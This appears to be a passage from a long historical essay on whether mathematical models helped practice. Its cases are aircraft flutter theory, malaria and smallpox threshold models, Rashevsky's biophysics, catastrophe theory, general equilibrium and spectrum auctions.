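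In France, Henri Villat became a leader of his profession with a theory of the same kind as Rayleigh's. French engineers had some reason to distrust mathematicians. The ballistics expert Emmanuel Vallier had calculated in 1904–05 that aeroplanes were impractical, but Alberto Santos-Dumont flew one near Paris in 1906. *Audacity or Precision* (Aubin 2010) describes how Villat extended the theory of wakes to obstacles of many shapes, with results that his contemporaries thought beautiful. But in 1930 the engineer Maurice Biot wrote that the results "only very roughly account for data". Designers were also looking for shapes that left as little wake as possible, so the theory applied to less and less of what they built. Villat nevertheless edited a major journal, supervised many doctoral students, and in 1929 took a chair that the Air Ministry had established at the Sorbonne. Aubin suggests that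 his work suited a French wish after the war for mathematics that was neither purely abstract nor merely practical.

### Flutter

The mathematics of the wing did more for safety when engineers applied it to flutter, a vibration that takes its energy from the passing air and can break an aircraft apart. One form involves the aileron, the hinged flap near the wingtip that a pilot uses to roll the aircraft. If most of the aileron's weight lies behind the hinge, then when a gust bends the wing upwards, the aileron lags and hangs down relative to the wing, which increases the lift and pushes the wing further up. When the wing springs back, the aileron lags the other way, and the loss of lift drives the wing further down. At low speeds the air takes more energy out of this motion than it puts in, but above a critical speed each swing is larger than the last. A wing can also flutter without any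 help from the aileron, by bending and twisting at the same time.

The first recorded case of flutter was in 1916, according to the NASA report *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995). The body of a Handley Page bomber twisted while the flaps on either side of its tail swung in opposite directions. The flaps moved independently, and joining them with a tube solved the problem. Flutter between wings and ailerons was common during the First World War. It became a danger to the wings themselves from about 1925, as aircraft flew faster and builders gave up external bracing wires.

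The best early remedy came from A. G. von Baumhauer and C. Koning, who suggested balancing the weight of the aileron about its hinge so that it would no longer lag. In *Aeroplane Wing Flutter*, Frazer (1929) believed that their 1923 paper also started the theory of wing oscillations, so the theory and the remedy appeared together. Other engineers were still experimenting with whole aircraft. The Gisborne Times' *Flutter of Death* (1927) describes how investigators fitted a new type of aileron to an aircraft that had fluttered before. The pilot then dived it at 210 miles an hour while moving the ailerons violently, and it did not flutter.

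R. A. Frazer and W. J. Duncan published a report on wing flutter in 1928. *The flutter of monoplanes, biplanes and tail units* (Frazer and Duncan, 1931) describes that report as containing the essentials of a "tolerably general theory" and dealing in detail with how to prevent wing flutter in monoplanes. Frazer drew out a rule that designers could follow. The critical speed, at which flutter begins, rises markedly if the wing's centre of mass is as far forward as its flexural centre, the point where a load bends the wing without twisting it. Designers can move the centre of mass forward by shifting weight towards the front of the wing.

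In 1934 Theodore Theodorsen, of the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, gave engineers a way to calculate the critical speed. Theodorsen, in *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*, started from the same assumptions as the circulation model: frictionless air that leaves the rear edge smoothly. He applied them to a wing that was already vibrating. He considered only very small vibrations, and only the borderline at which they neither grow nor die away, because that is where flutter begins. He also ignored friction inside the structure. Friction raises the critical speed, so leaving it out makes the calculated speed err on the safe side. For a wing that bends and twists, the result is

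flutter speed = (2F / c) × √(C / (πρ))

where c is again the width of the wing and C is its resistance to twisting, per unit of span. F is a number that depends on where the wing's weight lies and how its natural rates of bending and twisting compare, and Theodorsen supplied tables that shortened the work of finding it. The formula shows a designer what to change. If a wing becomes four times as stiff in both bending and twisting and nothing else changes, F stays the same and the flutter speed doubles.

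Theodorsen tested the theory on small wings held by springs in a wind tunnel. For bending combined with twisting, the measured speeds agreed almost perfectly with the calculated ones. For bending combined with aileron movement, he calculated that flutter should start at one speed and stop at a higher one. In the tunnel, a small increase in speed near the upper limit took the wing from violent flutter to complete rest. This is strong evidence for the theory, because nobody would expect that result from the general idea that faster flight is more dangerous. The results for twisting combined with aileron movement were less clear because friction in the hinge blurred the boundary. Perry (2019) recomputed the examples by computer in *Theodorsen's and Garrick's Computational Aeroelasticity, Revisited*. He called the theory "flawless" but found errors in the original hand calculations.

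The figures are too patchy to show whether fewer aircraft broke up as a result. *Status of wing flutter* (Küssner, 1936) surveyed thirteen cases of flutter on aeroplanes and traced most to unbalanced ailerons, the fault that von Baumhauer and Koning had shown how to correct. Kehoe writes that engineers usually eliminated later, milder cases of this kind by adding more balance, which is good evidence that the remedy worked. But his counts for 1947 to 1956 include 21 cases of control surfaces vibrating near the speed of sound, 11 of flutter in small tabs on the control surfaces of military aircraft, and 7 involving engines or loads hung from the aircraft. We cannot turn these counts into a rate without the number of flights. Many of these cases happened at speeds or on designs beyond those that Theodorsen had analysed, and his theory treats air as incompressible, which is a bad approximation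 near the speed of sound.

### Did aviation leave trial and error behind?

In RESI's account, fly-fix-fly ended once people could model phenomena such as turbulence, but turbulence is an awkward example. Prandtl's theory of the wing succeeded partly because it avoided turbulent, separated air, and Starr says that the Navier–Stokes equations gave useful results only once advanced computers were available. Rough air also continued to reveal faults that tests had missed. In 1986 the Transavia PL12, a small Australian aircraft, went through its flutter tests without trouble, but on a later flight in rough weather its rudder and tail boom shook violently.

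Flutter is a better example for RESI, since engineers could calculate a critical speed before building the aircraft and change the design to raise it. But models did not replace trial and error after 1934. The first formal flight tests for flutter began in 1935, when von Schlippe in Germany shook aircraft in flight at gradually increasing speeds and watched for a rise in the vibration. Before that, pilots had flown to top speed to see whether the aircraft held together. Von Schlippe's method was safer, but a Junkers airliner still fluttered and crashed during such tests in 1938, probably because the equipment for shaking it and recording the response was inadequate.

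Flutter kept recurring in new designs. Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New* reports that two Lockheed Electra airliners broke up within six months because of flutter involving their propellers. It also describes six accidents from 2006 onwards involving a light aircraft, the Zodiac CH 601XL, which led US investigators to ask for its grounding. Flutter may also have contributed to the crash of a business jet prototype, according to AIN's *Investigators Say Flutter Might Have Felled Grob SPn* (2007). Prevention depends on pilots and mechanics as well as designers, because a balanced aileron doesn't protect an aircraft that is flown above its speed limit or has a slack control cable.

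People who explain aviation's safety record today tend to emphasise practice more than theory. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor interviewed by Stanford University (2025), attributes it to incremental improvements that involved risk-taking and repeated testing. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, credits hard lessons and shared information. These judgements are about all of aviation, where flutter is one danger among many, so they do not show that flutter theory was unimportant.

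RESI's claim is therefore about half right. Better models did let engineers prevent some failures during design, but fly-fix-fly continued alongside them in a more careful form. Kehoe explains that test pilots must still fly close to the critical speed to detect flutter, because they cannot reliably extrapolate from lower speeds and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Schwochow (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, describes how engineers shook a replica of a historic flying wing on the ground before its first flight to check that it would behave like the original, even though the original design had already flown successfully.

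## How did equations help people control epidemics?

Public health officials have used the mathematics of epidemics to work out where to break a chain of infection and how much effort it will take, much as engineers used flutter theory to work out which properties of a wing to change. Officials have had fewer chances to check the mathematics, because they can't run controlled experiments on epidemics the way engineers can test wings in a wind tunnel. The campaigns against malaria and smallpox come closest to such a test.

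### Ross's mosquito threshold

In 1897 Ronald Ross, a British military doctor in India, showed that mosquitoes transmit malaria. He wanted to control the disease by killing larvae in the water where mosquitoes breed, but a trial of this method at Mian Mir in British India failed. Ross responded in 1904 with a model of how adult mosquitoes wander. Because they drift into a cleared area from outside, its centre will be free of mosquitoes only if the area is large. A failed trial was therefore evidence against the method only if the cleared area had been large enough.

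Killing every mosquito was clearly impossible, but Ross's second model, produced in 1908, implied that it was also unnecessary. *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012) describes how he found a critical number of mosquitoes per person below which malaria cannot sustain itself. Suppose there are 40 mosquitoes per person, and each malaria patient leads to four new cases before recovering. With 10 mosquitoes per person, each patient leads to one new case, and the disease holds steady. With eight, 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, then 51, and malaria dies out even though a fifth of the mosquitoes remain.

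Ross could show that a threshold existed but couldn't calculate it for a real town, because nobody yet knew how to measure quantities such as a mosquito's lifespan. In the early 1930s the entomologists Davey and Gordon counted infectious mosquitoes and compared the counts with infections in people. More infectious mosquitoes went with more malaria, but the numbers agreed poorly.

### How many people must be immune?

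Anderson McKendrick, who had been with Ross in Sierra Leone, and the chemist William Kermack published a general model of epidemics in 1927. In its simplest version, s is the share of the population who can still catch the disease and i is the share who are infectious:

rate of change of s = −βsi

rate of change of i = βsi − γi

Here β measures how readily the infection passes between people, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover and become immune. Infections increase only while βs is greater than γ. An epidemic can therefore end while many people have never caught the disease, because those still infectious meet too few people they can infect.

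Epidemiologists now summarise this with the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. In this model R = β/γ. (Kermack and McKendrick did not use R themselves, according to *Comprehending symmetry in epidemiology*.) If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects only R(1 − v) others. The disease declines when this is less than one, which means that

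v > 1 − 1/R

For a disease with an R of 15, a typical figure for measles, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93 per cent. At that level, 14 of the 15 people whom a patient would have infected are immune. If a vaccine protects 97 per cent of those who receive it, officials have to vaccinate about 96 per cent of the population to reach that threshold. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

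Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and their curve rose and fell much as the deaths did. But the mathematician Nicolas Bacaër, as reported in *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, objected that the deaths were a by-product of plague in rats and mice, which had come and gone with the seasons since at least 1897. The epidemic may have ended because the season changed rather than because the disease ran out of people to infect. Many epidemics rise and fall, so fitting one well is weak evidence about the cause.

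*Mathematical epidemiology* points out that public health physicians, not mathematicians, laid the foundations of this kind of modelling. Ross, for example, was trying to control a disease before he had an equation for it. This may help explain why people used these models while biologists ignored some other mathematical biology.

### Macdonald and the old mosquito

DDT, an insecticide that came into use during the Second World War, let malaria workers target adult mosquitoes. Once sprayed on the inside walls of a house, it could go on for months killing the mosquitoes that rested there. In the 1950s George Macdonald, the director of the Ross Institute, worked out why this was so effective.

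A mosquito that bites an infectious person cannot pass malaria on until the parasites have developed inside it, which takes 10 to 16 days. Most infected mosquitoes die first, so only old mosquitoes transmit malaria. Smith, Smith and Hay (2009), in *Measuring Malaria for Elimination*, write Macdonald's formula as

R = ma²bcpⁿ / (r(−ln p))

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person and a is the number of times each mosquito bites a human per day. The a appears twice because a mosquito must bite once to pick up the parasite and again to pass it on. The chances that those bites cause infection are c and b, and 1/r is how long a person stays infectious. Finally, p is the chance that a mosquito survives a given day, and n is the number of days the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito.

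If n is 10 and p is 0.9, a mosquito has a 35 per cent chance of surviving the ten days (0.9¹⁰), and those that survive live another 9.5 days on average (1/(−ln 0.9)). Multiplying the two gives 3.3. If spraying cuts p to 0.8, the chance of surviving falls to 11 per cent and the remaining life to 4.5 days, which gives 0.48. R therefore falls about sevenfold, whereas halving the number of mosquitoes would only halve it.

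Macdonald's calculation understates the effect because it holds the number of mosquitoes fixed. If the same number hatch each day but each lives a shorter time, fewer will be alive at any time. Smith, Battle and colleagues account for this, which makes the reduction in the example about fifteenfold.

The formula was a strong argument for spraying houses instead of draining marshes, but it did not lead anyone to discover the method. Smith, Smith and Hay note that demonstration projects had already proved by 1950 that DDT was highly effective. Macdonald explained why field workers had succeeded, and others then used his explanation to argue for doing the same almost everywhere.

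### The campaign to eradicate malaria

In 1955 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. Macdonald's model added to the support the plan had from the DDT trials and a good deal of politics, according to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011). Some supporters wanted to act quickly because mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT in 1951.

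The planners also used the theory to estimate how long they would need to spray. An untreated infection lasts about 200 days, so if spraying stopped all transmission, the share of people carrying parasites should fall by about 80 per cent a year. After three years it would be less than 1 per cent of its starting value (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The planners therefore expected to spray intensively for about three years and then watch for the last cases.

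Malaria cases fell sharply in many places. *Global Fight against Malaria* reports that cases in India fell from 75 million to a few thousand, and *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* reports that cases in Brazil fell from 6 million to 37,000. *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich countries. But the programme left out most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst. Sri Lanka, once a model for training malaria specialists, had a serious epidemic in 1968–69 after its surveillance system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures. In 1969 the WHO's members accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it instead.

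It is hard to say how much the theory contributed to the success. Nájera and colleagues observe that most of the gains came in areas that already had good control programmes, and *A sticky situation* mentions economic development as another possible cause of the decline. DDT would have killed mosquitoes without a formula for R. We can't blame the failure mainly on the theory either. Smith, Battle and colleagues call the collapse in funding the direct cause. The United States had provided over 85 per cent of the programme's special account at the WHO, and stopped contributing in 1963. Resistance to insecticides and drugs made the work harder, and the organisers had assumed that they needed no further research.

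In at least one place, though, a number from the theory contributed to a bad decision. At Pare-Taveta, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, the share of people with parasites fell throughout a pilot spraying programme, but by less than the expected 80 per cent a year. The organisers stopped spraying after three and a half years, while the share was still falling. Smith, Smith and Hay explain that people in such places often carry several infections at once, so they take longer to clear them all. Macdonald had tried to model multiple infections in 1950, but because of a misunderstanding with a collaborator, his equations described a different process from the one in his text.

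### Garki

The WHO and the Nigerian government ran a much more careful test in Garki, a district of northern Nigeria, from 1969 to 1976. An earlier model had differed considerably from the field results at nearby Kankiya. At Garki, the researchers built a better model while they collected the data. *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) describes about a year and a half of baseline measurements, followed by 18 months of treatment. The team sprayed houses with propoxur, probably the most effective insecticide then available, and in some villages also gave antimalarial drugs to everyone they could reach. They planned to follow about 2,000 people under each treatment and 2,000 in untreated villages.

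| Treatment | Villages | People | Share of people with parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying only | 104 | 32,828 | Fell by about a quarter |
| Spraying, and drugs every 10 weeks | 54 | 14,129 | Fell considerably, but rose to 30% in the second wet season |
| Spraying, and drugs fortnightly in the wet season but only every 10 weeks in the dry | 6 | 1,810 | Fell to 1–5% |

None of the treatments stopped transmission. Spraying cut *vectorial capacity* by about 90 per cent. This is the part of R that depends on mosquitoes, and it measures the number of infectious bites that would eventually result from mosquitoes biting one infectious person for a day. But before spraying it had been about a thousand times the level malaria needs to persist, so afterwards it was still about a hundred times that level.

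The Garki model also shows why a 90 per cent cut in vectorial capacity can leave so many people infected. Its formula for a person's daily chance of catching malaria is

h = g(1 − e^(−Cy))

where C is the vectorial capacity, y is the share of people who are infectious, and g is the chance that a day with infectious bites leads to an infection. The researchers estimated g at 0.097. If 5 per cent of people are infectious and C is 20, an uninfected person catches malaria after about 16 days on average. If spraying cuts C to 2, this rises to about 108 days. But in the fitted model an infection in someone without immunity lasts more than a year, so most people will still be infected at any given time.

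Spraying could not do better because some mosquitoes rested outdoors after feeding and never touched the insecticide. Macdonald's calculation assumes that every mosquito runs the same risk. If a tenth of them always stay outdoors, even an insecticide that kills all the others immediately leaves a tenth of the transmission. The researchers learned where the mosquitoes rested by catching them. They could also rule out other explanations, since they had sprayed nearly every building, the insecticide killed the mosquitoes that touched it, and mosquitoes and people arriving from unsprayed villages made little difference.

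To test the model, the researchers estimated three of its parameters from one year's data in two villages. They then compared its output with three years of observations in four villages, one of which they had also used for the fitting, and with observations from Kisumu, Kenya, where another team had sprayed a different insecticide. The output agreed fairly well with the observations, except in the two untreated Garki villages in 1972. The agreement in Kenya is more impressive because the researchers kept the parameters from Garki. The Garki comparison was not very demanding, because multiplying or dividing the vectorial capacity by ten changed the model's output relatively little. A large error in that measurement could therefore have gone unnoticed.

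The researchers also had to enter into the model the vectorial capacity they had measured during the spraying. They could calculate how many people would have parasites if spraying cut vectorial capacity by a given amount, but not how large the cut would be. Molineaux and Gramiccia write that finding this out requires a local trial. They recommended using the model to compare possible plans, as the team had already done at Garki. Simulations with an early version suggested that giving drugs every five weeks would do little better than giving them every ten, so the team chose ten for the second group of villages.

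The main practical advice came from the trial itself. Molineaux and Gramiccia advised against both spraying and mass drug treatment in the rural savanna, and proposed supplying every village with cheap chloroquine, an antimalarial drug, to treat fevers. The costly treatments had helped while they lasted, and infant deaths had fallen significantly. But where people had received drugs most often, malaria rose temporarily above its old level in the first wet season after treatment ended, because people had lost some immunity.

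### Smallpox

Smallpox looked like a better subject for threshold calculations, because it passes directly from person to person and a vaccine protects against it. *Smallpox* (Small, 2011), a review of two memoirs of the eradication campaign, reports that the disease once infected almost every child in large cities and killed 30 per cent of them. The WHO at first asked countries to vaccinate 80 per cent of their people, a figure based on field experience. The epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May later calculated a threshold of 70 to 80 per cent, which corresponds to an R between about 3.3 and 5.

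Some countries got rid of smallpox this way, but others met the target and still had outbreaks. *Herd immunity* reports that India reached the target in 1973 and had 88,114 cases that year. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes a 1969 survey in Central Java, which found that over 95 per cent of the 23 million inhabitants had received the vaccine. Yet the region recorded more than 1,700 cases that year, nearly all of them among people the vaccinators had missed.

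With an R of 5 and 95 per cent of people immune, each case should infect only 0.25 others if the unvaccinated 5 per cent, more than a million people, live scattered among everyone else. But if some of them live together in one neighbourhood, a case there can still infect nearly five others. Vaccinators often revaccinated people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, which raised the number of vaccinations but protected few new people.

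The WHO moved to surveillance and containment, in which health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. They found that this controlled transmission even where vaccination coverage was far below 80 per cent, and smallpox was gone by 1980. R helps to explain why. If each patient would otherwise infect five people on average, preventing more than four of those infections per patient will end the outbreak, however few people in the rest of the country are immune. But the evidence that health workers could find patients quickly enough came from fieldwork.

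Rinderpest, a disease of cattle, is the only infection that vaccinators have eradicated by raising immunity above the threshold, according to *Herd immunity*.

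## Why did some mathematical sciences stay elegant and unused?

Ronald Ross set out to control malaria and then looked for equations that would help, whereas Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who turned to biology in the late 1920s, started with equations and looked for living things they might describe. A major foundation paid for Rashevsky's work, but few biologists found a use for it. Catastrophe theory ran into similar trouble in the social sciences in the 1970s, and economists have struggled to derive predictions from one of their most celebrated theorems. Other theorists in biology and economics did better on related problems, so we can compare their work with these cases.

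### Rashevsky's spherical cells

In the 1920s Rashevsky worked for the electrical company Westinghouse, where he studied how tiny droplets in a liquid grow and split. *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham, 2004) retells his story of asking a biologist at a party whether living cells divide in the same way. The biologist replied that nobody knew, and that nobody could know, because this was biology, which Rashevsky took as a challenge.

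In his simplest model, the cell is a sphere of radius r in a liquid that contains food at concentration n₀. The concentration inside the cell is n. Food enters through the surface, and the cell uses it up throughout its volume:

food entering per second = 4πr²h(n₀ − n)

food used per second = (4/3)πr³qn

Here h measures how easily food enters and q how fast the cell uses it. When the two rates balance,

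n = n₀ / (1 + qr/(3h))

When qr/(3h) equals 1, the concentration inside the cell is half that outside. If the radius doubles, it falls to a third of that outside, because the cell's volume grows faster than its surface. Rashevsky added surface tension and other forces, and tried to calculate the size at which the spherical cell would split in two.

Other biologists would have recognised this picture of the cell. The physiologist Ralph Lillie also compared cells to oil droplets and thought surface tension helped to divide them. But Rashevsky's papers on cell division dealt only with idealised cells, while Lillie experimented on real ones, putting sea urchin eggs into dilute seawater at different stages of division and counting how many burst.

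The Rockefeller Foundation supported Rashevsky, and in 1934 he moved to the University of Chicago. Biologists were divided about his work. W. J. V. Osterhout, a physiologist at the Rockefeller Institute, thought him ignorant of biology and "poetic, rather than scientific", but wanted to encourage him if he would work with a competent biologist. The Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang complained more specifically that Rashevsky often reached a point in a derivation where he could go several ways, and that he increasingly chose the way that kept the mathematics simple. His conclusions therefore depended partly on what was convenient to calculate.

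Rashevsky defended his cells against the charge that they were unreal by pointing out that physicists get practical results from studying "ideal fluids", which do not exist (1938 book, quoted in Abraham 2002, *(Physio)logical Circuits*). Prandtl's theory of the wing did get practical results from an ideal fluid, but it gave a figure for lift that engineers could check in a wind tunnel. Rashevsky did not think his theories needed that kind of success. He wrote in 1936 that mathematical biophysics was interesting partly for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". By 1945 he had also published on the movement of snakes, the sizes of cities and visual aesthetics. His former student Alvin Weinberg thought he covered so much that he could hardly test any one model decisively.

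The Rockefeller money ran out in 1952, and the university cut Rashevsky's group sharply in the mid-1950s. The university's cuts may have been partly political, so they are weak evidence about the work itself. One of his students recalled that congressional investigators had accused members of the group of communist sympathies, and that Rashevsky had refused to get rid of them.

### Predicting the speed of a nerve impulse

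Rashevsky also theorized that an electric current produces two substances in a nerve, one exciting and one inhibiting, and that the nerve fires when the first outweighs the second. He did not specify what the substances were. At a 1936 meeting, the physiologist Harry Grundfest objected that a constant in Rashevsky's formula for the speed of a nerve impulse changed with the type of stimulus and the experimental set-up.

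Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley began with measurements. They used a nerve fibre from a squid, which is thick enough to hold an electrode along its inside. With a technique called the voltage clamp, they held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value and recorded the current that flowed. By repeating this at many voltages, they found how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane, and how this changes over thousandths of a second. They fitted equations to these records and then calculated what the fibre would do without the clamp. For the speed of an impulse they used

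speed = √(Ka / (2RC))

where a is the radius of the fibre, R the electrical resistance of the material inside it, and C the charge that each unit of membrane stores per volt. K is a number that they found by solving their equations for the membrane. With K at 10,470 per second, a radius of 0.0238 centimetres, R at 35.4 ohm-centimetres and C at one millionth of a farad per square centimetre, the formula gives 18.8 metres per second. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) measured 21.2 metres per second in the same fibre, so the calculated speed was about 11 per cent too low.

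The result is impressive because they had not used any measured speed to choose K. They took the constants in their equations entirely from the clamp records and did not adjust them afterwards. The same equations gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and the right recovery time before the nerve could fire again. But the equations also gave too large an exchange of potassium, an error the two men could not satisfactorily explain. They warned that the agreement was not evidence for the physical mechanism they had in mind, since quite different equations might have done as well.

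Hodgkin and Huxley also idealised to keep their equations simple, for instance by treating the membrane as a perfect store of charge. But they had techniques that did not exist when Rashevsky published his nerve theory in 1933, so comparing him with them is a little unfair. The physiologist A. V. Hill, who published a similar theory in 1936, is a fairer comparison. Abraham reports that Bernard Katz compared Rashevsky's and Hill's theories in 1939 and saw little fundamental difference, except that Hill had tested his predictions extensively.

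The squid equations eventually became useful in medicine. In *Biophysics and systems biology*, Noble recalls applying Hodgkin and Huxley's ideas to the heart's electrical activity for his doctorate, which Hodgkin examined in 1961. Drug-safety researchers now use heart models derived from such work to estimate whether a new drug could cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

### Catastrophe theory and the prison riot

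The French mathematician René Thom studied systems in which causes change gradually but behaviour sometimes jumps. He proved that, for a broad class of systems controlled by no more than four factors, the jumps take only seven basic forms, which he called elementary catastrophes. In *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article in Scientific American, the British topologist Christopher Zeeman suggested that Thom's work could give the "inexact" sciences a mathematical language. He expected its most important uses to be in biology and the social sciences.

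The form he used most was the *cusp*, in which the system settles at a value of x that satisfies

x³ = a + bx

Here x is the behaviour, a pushes it up or down, and b determines whether it can jump. If b is zero or negative, x changes smoothly with a. Suppose instead that b is 3 and a rises slowly from a low value. Then x rises gradually to −1, which it reaches when a is 2. At that point the equilibrium disappears, and x jumps to 2. If a then falls, x does not jump back until a reaches −2.

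Zeeman's main example was a dog that is both angry and frightened. Roughly, a is the dog's rage minus its fear, and b rises with both. If an angry dog grows more afraid, it keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly runs. To make it attack again, someone would have to make it much angrier than it was when it ran.

*A model for prison disturbances* (Zeeman et al., 1975) applied the idea to riots, with x as disorder, a as tension and b as the prisoners' alienation. Disorder rises and falls with tension when alienation is low. But when alienation is high, the prison stays quiet as tension builds, until a small extra grievance starts a riot. Calm then returns only when tension has fallen far below the level at which the riot began. The team compared the model with records from Gartree, an English prison that had serious trouble in 1972, and estimated tension partly from the number of prisoners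 who reported sick.

In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked models of this kind in *Nature*. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) examined a model of war that Zeeman helped write. They argued that its catastrophes merely restated the fact that sudden changes happen. The dog example partly supports them, because Zeeman derived the surface's shape from the observation that an angry, frightened dog will either attack or flee, and so built the two extremes into the model from the start.

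The delayed return, though, is a further, testable claim. Zeeman applied the cusp to fish that defend a nest. He deduced that a fish fleeing home from a larger rival will turn to fight only when it is quite close to the nest, whereas a fish chasing a rival away will give up farther from the nest. A diver could test this by measuring both distances.

In the example above, the riot starts when a reaches 2, but a prison governor cannot learn from Thom's theorem how many sick prisoners correspond to 2. The theorem applies only after someone has stretched and bent the scales on which the factors are measured, and only in a small region around each cusp. *Catastrophe Theory*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Zeeman's article, notes that social scientists did not always appreciate these two limits. To find the right scale for a prison, researchers would need records of many riots.

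Zeeman and others replied to the critics in Nature. Defenders of the theory complained that the critics had focused on its weakest applications and neglected physics. The defenders had a good case, since the encyclopedia entry reports that physicists and engineers have successfully applied the methods behind the classification to models with precise data. For example, an engineer studying how a beam buckles already has equations for the beam. The cusp follows from those equations, so the engineer can calculate the load at which the beam will buckle.

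### What Arrow and Debreu proved

In 1954 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that a competitive economy has a *general equilibrium*, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. They assumed, among other things, that nobody is big enough to influence prices and that large factories have no cost advantage over small ones.

Suppose people trade only two goods, apples and bread. When apples are very cheap, people want more of them than there are, and when apples are very expensive, they want fewer. If the gap between demand and supply changes continuously with the price, it must be zero at some price in between. Arrow and Debreu used a more powerful theorem to prove the same thing for any number of goods.

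To predict what will happen after a bad harvest, an economist also needs to know how many equilibria there are and whether prices will return to the old one. Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu himself found that the theory leaves both questions open. Even if every shopper has consistent, ordinary preferences, the shoppers' total demand can behave in almost any way. For example, let p be the price of an apple in loaves of bread, and suppose that

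demand for apples minus supply = −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3)

Two ordinary shoppers could produce this curve over a range of prices that stays above zero. Their market is in equilibrium at a price of one, two or three loaves. At a price of 2.1, demand exceeds supply and the price will tend to rise towards three. At 1.9, it will tend to fall towards one. An economist who knows only that the shoppers are sensible cannot predict which will happen.

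In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that the theory does rule out some combinations of prices and incomes, if economists can observe each person's income separately. Governments also use computer models of general equilibrium to estimate the effects of taxes and tariffs. But modelers have to choose particular formulas for what consumers buy and firms produce, and the forecasts depend heavily on those choices.

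### Auctions

Auction theorists have an easier task, because they study a single market with written rules. In 1961 William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 should bid $100. Bidding $90 would not reduce the price they pay if they win, and could lose them the painting to someone who bid $95. Bidding more than $100 changes the result only if a rival has also bid more than $100, and a bidder who wins that way pays more than the painting is worth to them.

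New Zealand used this rule in 1990 to sell licences for radio frequencies. The economist John McMillan described the results in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994). One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, the second-highest bid. A student bid NZ$1 for a television licence in a small city and paid nothing, because nobody else bid. Advisers had forecast about NZ$250 million in revenue, but the government received about NZ$36 million.

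Vickrey's argument was still correct. The firm probably would not have bid NZ$100,000 if it had expected to pay that much, so the gap between the two bids exaggerates the loss. The government had set no minimum prices, and some licences attracted few bidders. It also sold many similar licences at the same time, whereas Vickrey's argument about the painting applies to the sale of a single item. A company that wanted any one of several licences had to guess which to bid for.

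The United States took more care over its first spectrum auctions in 1994. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed auctioning all the licences together over many rounds and closing no sale until bidding had stopped on every licence. Bidders could then watch prices and switch to a cheaper substitute. Milgrom and Wilson added a rule that bidders who were not active enough would lose the right to bid later, to discourage companies from waiting to see what others did. Charles Plott and colleagues at Caltech tested versions of the auction on volunteers. The first sale, of ten nationwide licences for paging services, raised about $617 million.

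Bidders soon found weaknesses in the auction design. Paul Klemperer, in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), describes a contest in 1996–97 between US West and a smaller firm, McLeod, for licence number 378. US West outbid McLeod on two other licences that it had shown no earlier interest in, with bids of $313,378 and $62,378. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to licence 378 and stopped bidding for it. The regulator later made bidders choose from preset amounts.

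In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Alvin Roth argued that market designers need experiments and computation to handle complications that simple theory leaves out, much as bridge builders who start from simple mechanics also have to deal with metal fatigue, soil and wind. He had met one such complication in the American system that assigns new doctors to hospitals. A theorem guarantees a stable assignment, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have, but the guarantee fails when couples want jobs in the same place. Roth and Elliott Peranson ran a new procedure on data from earlier years and still found stable assignments.

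The spectrum sales only partly support RESI's claim that auctions can be robust. Theory helped designers choose better rules, but Vickrey's rule had disappointing results in New Zealand, and the American rules needed repairs after bidders exploited them. This was fly-fix-fly again, and it was tolerable because a bad auction costs money but rarely hurts anyone. Kidney exchange would have been a better example for RESI. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver used matching theory to design exchanges in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and such exchanges have since led to thousands of transplants.

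### Von Neumann's warning, and a reply

In *The Mathematician* (1947), John von Neumann warned that a mathematical subject far from its empirical source may become "more and more purely aestheticizing" and break up into many insignificant branches. He thought the danger was smaller if neighbouring subjects stayed close to experience, or if the people involved had exceptionally good taste. Otherwise, the only remedy he saw was to return to the source for new ideas. Auction designers had to return to the evidence whenever bidders found a loophole. Rashevsky could keep working without doing so, especially after 1939, when he could publish in his own journal, the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, without the usual peer review.

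The best reply to von Neumann is that an unused theory may become useful later, perhaps in another field. Rashevsky made this argument in *Foundations of Mathematical Biophysics* (1934), observing that many engineering devices rest on discoveries that once seemed to have no practical use. "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), published in Rashevsky's journal, is one of the best examples.

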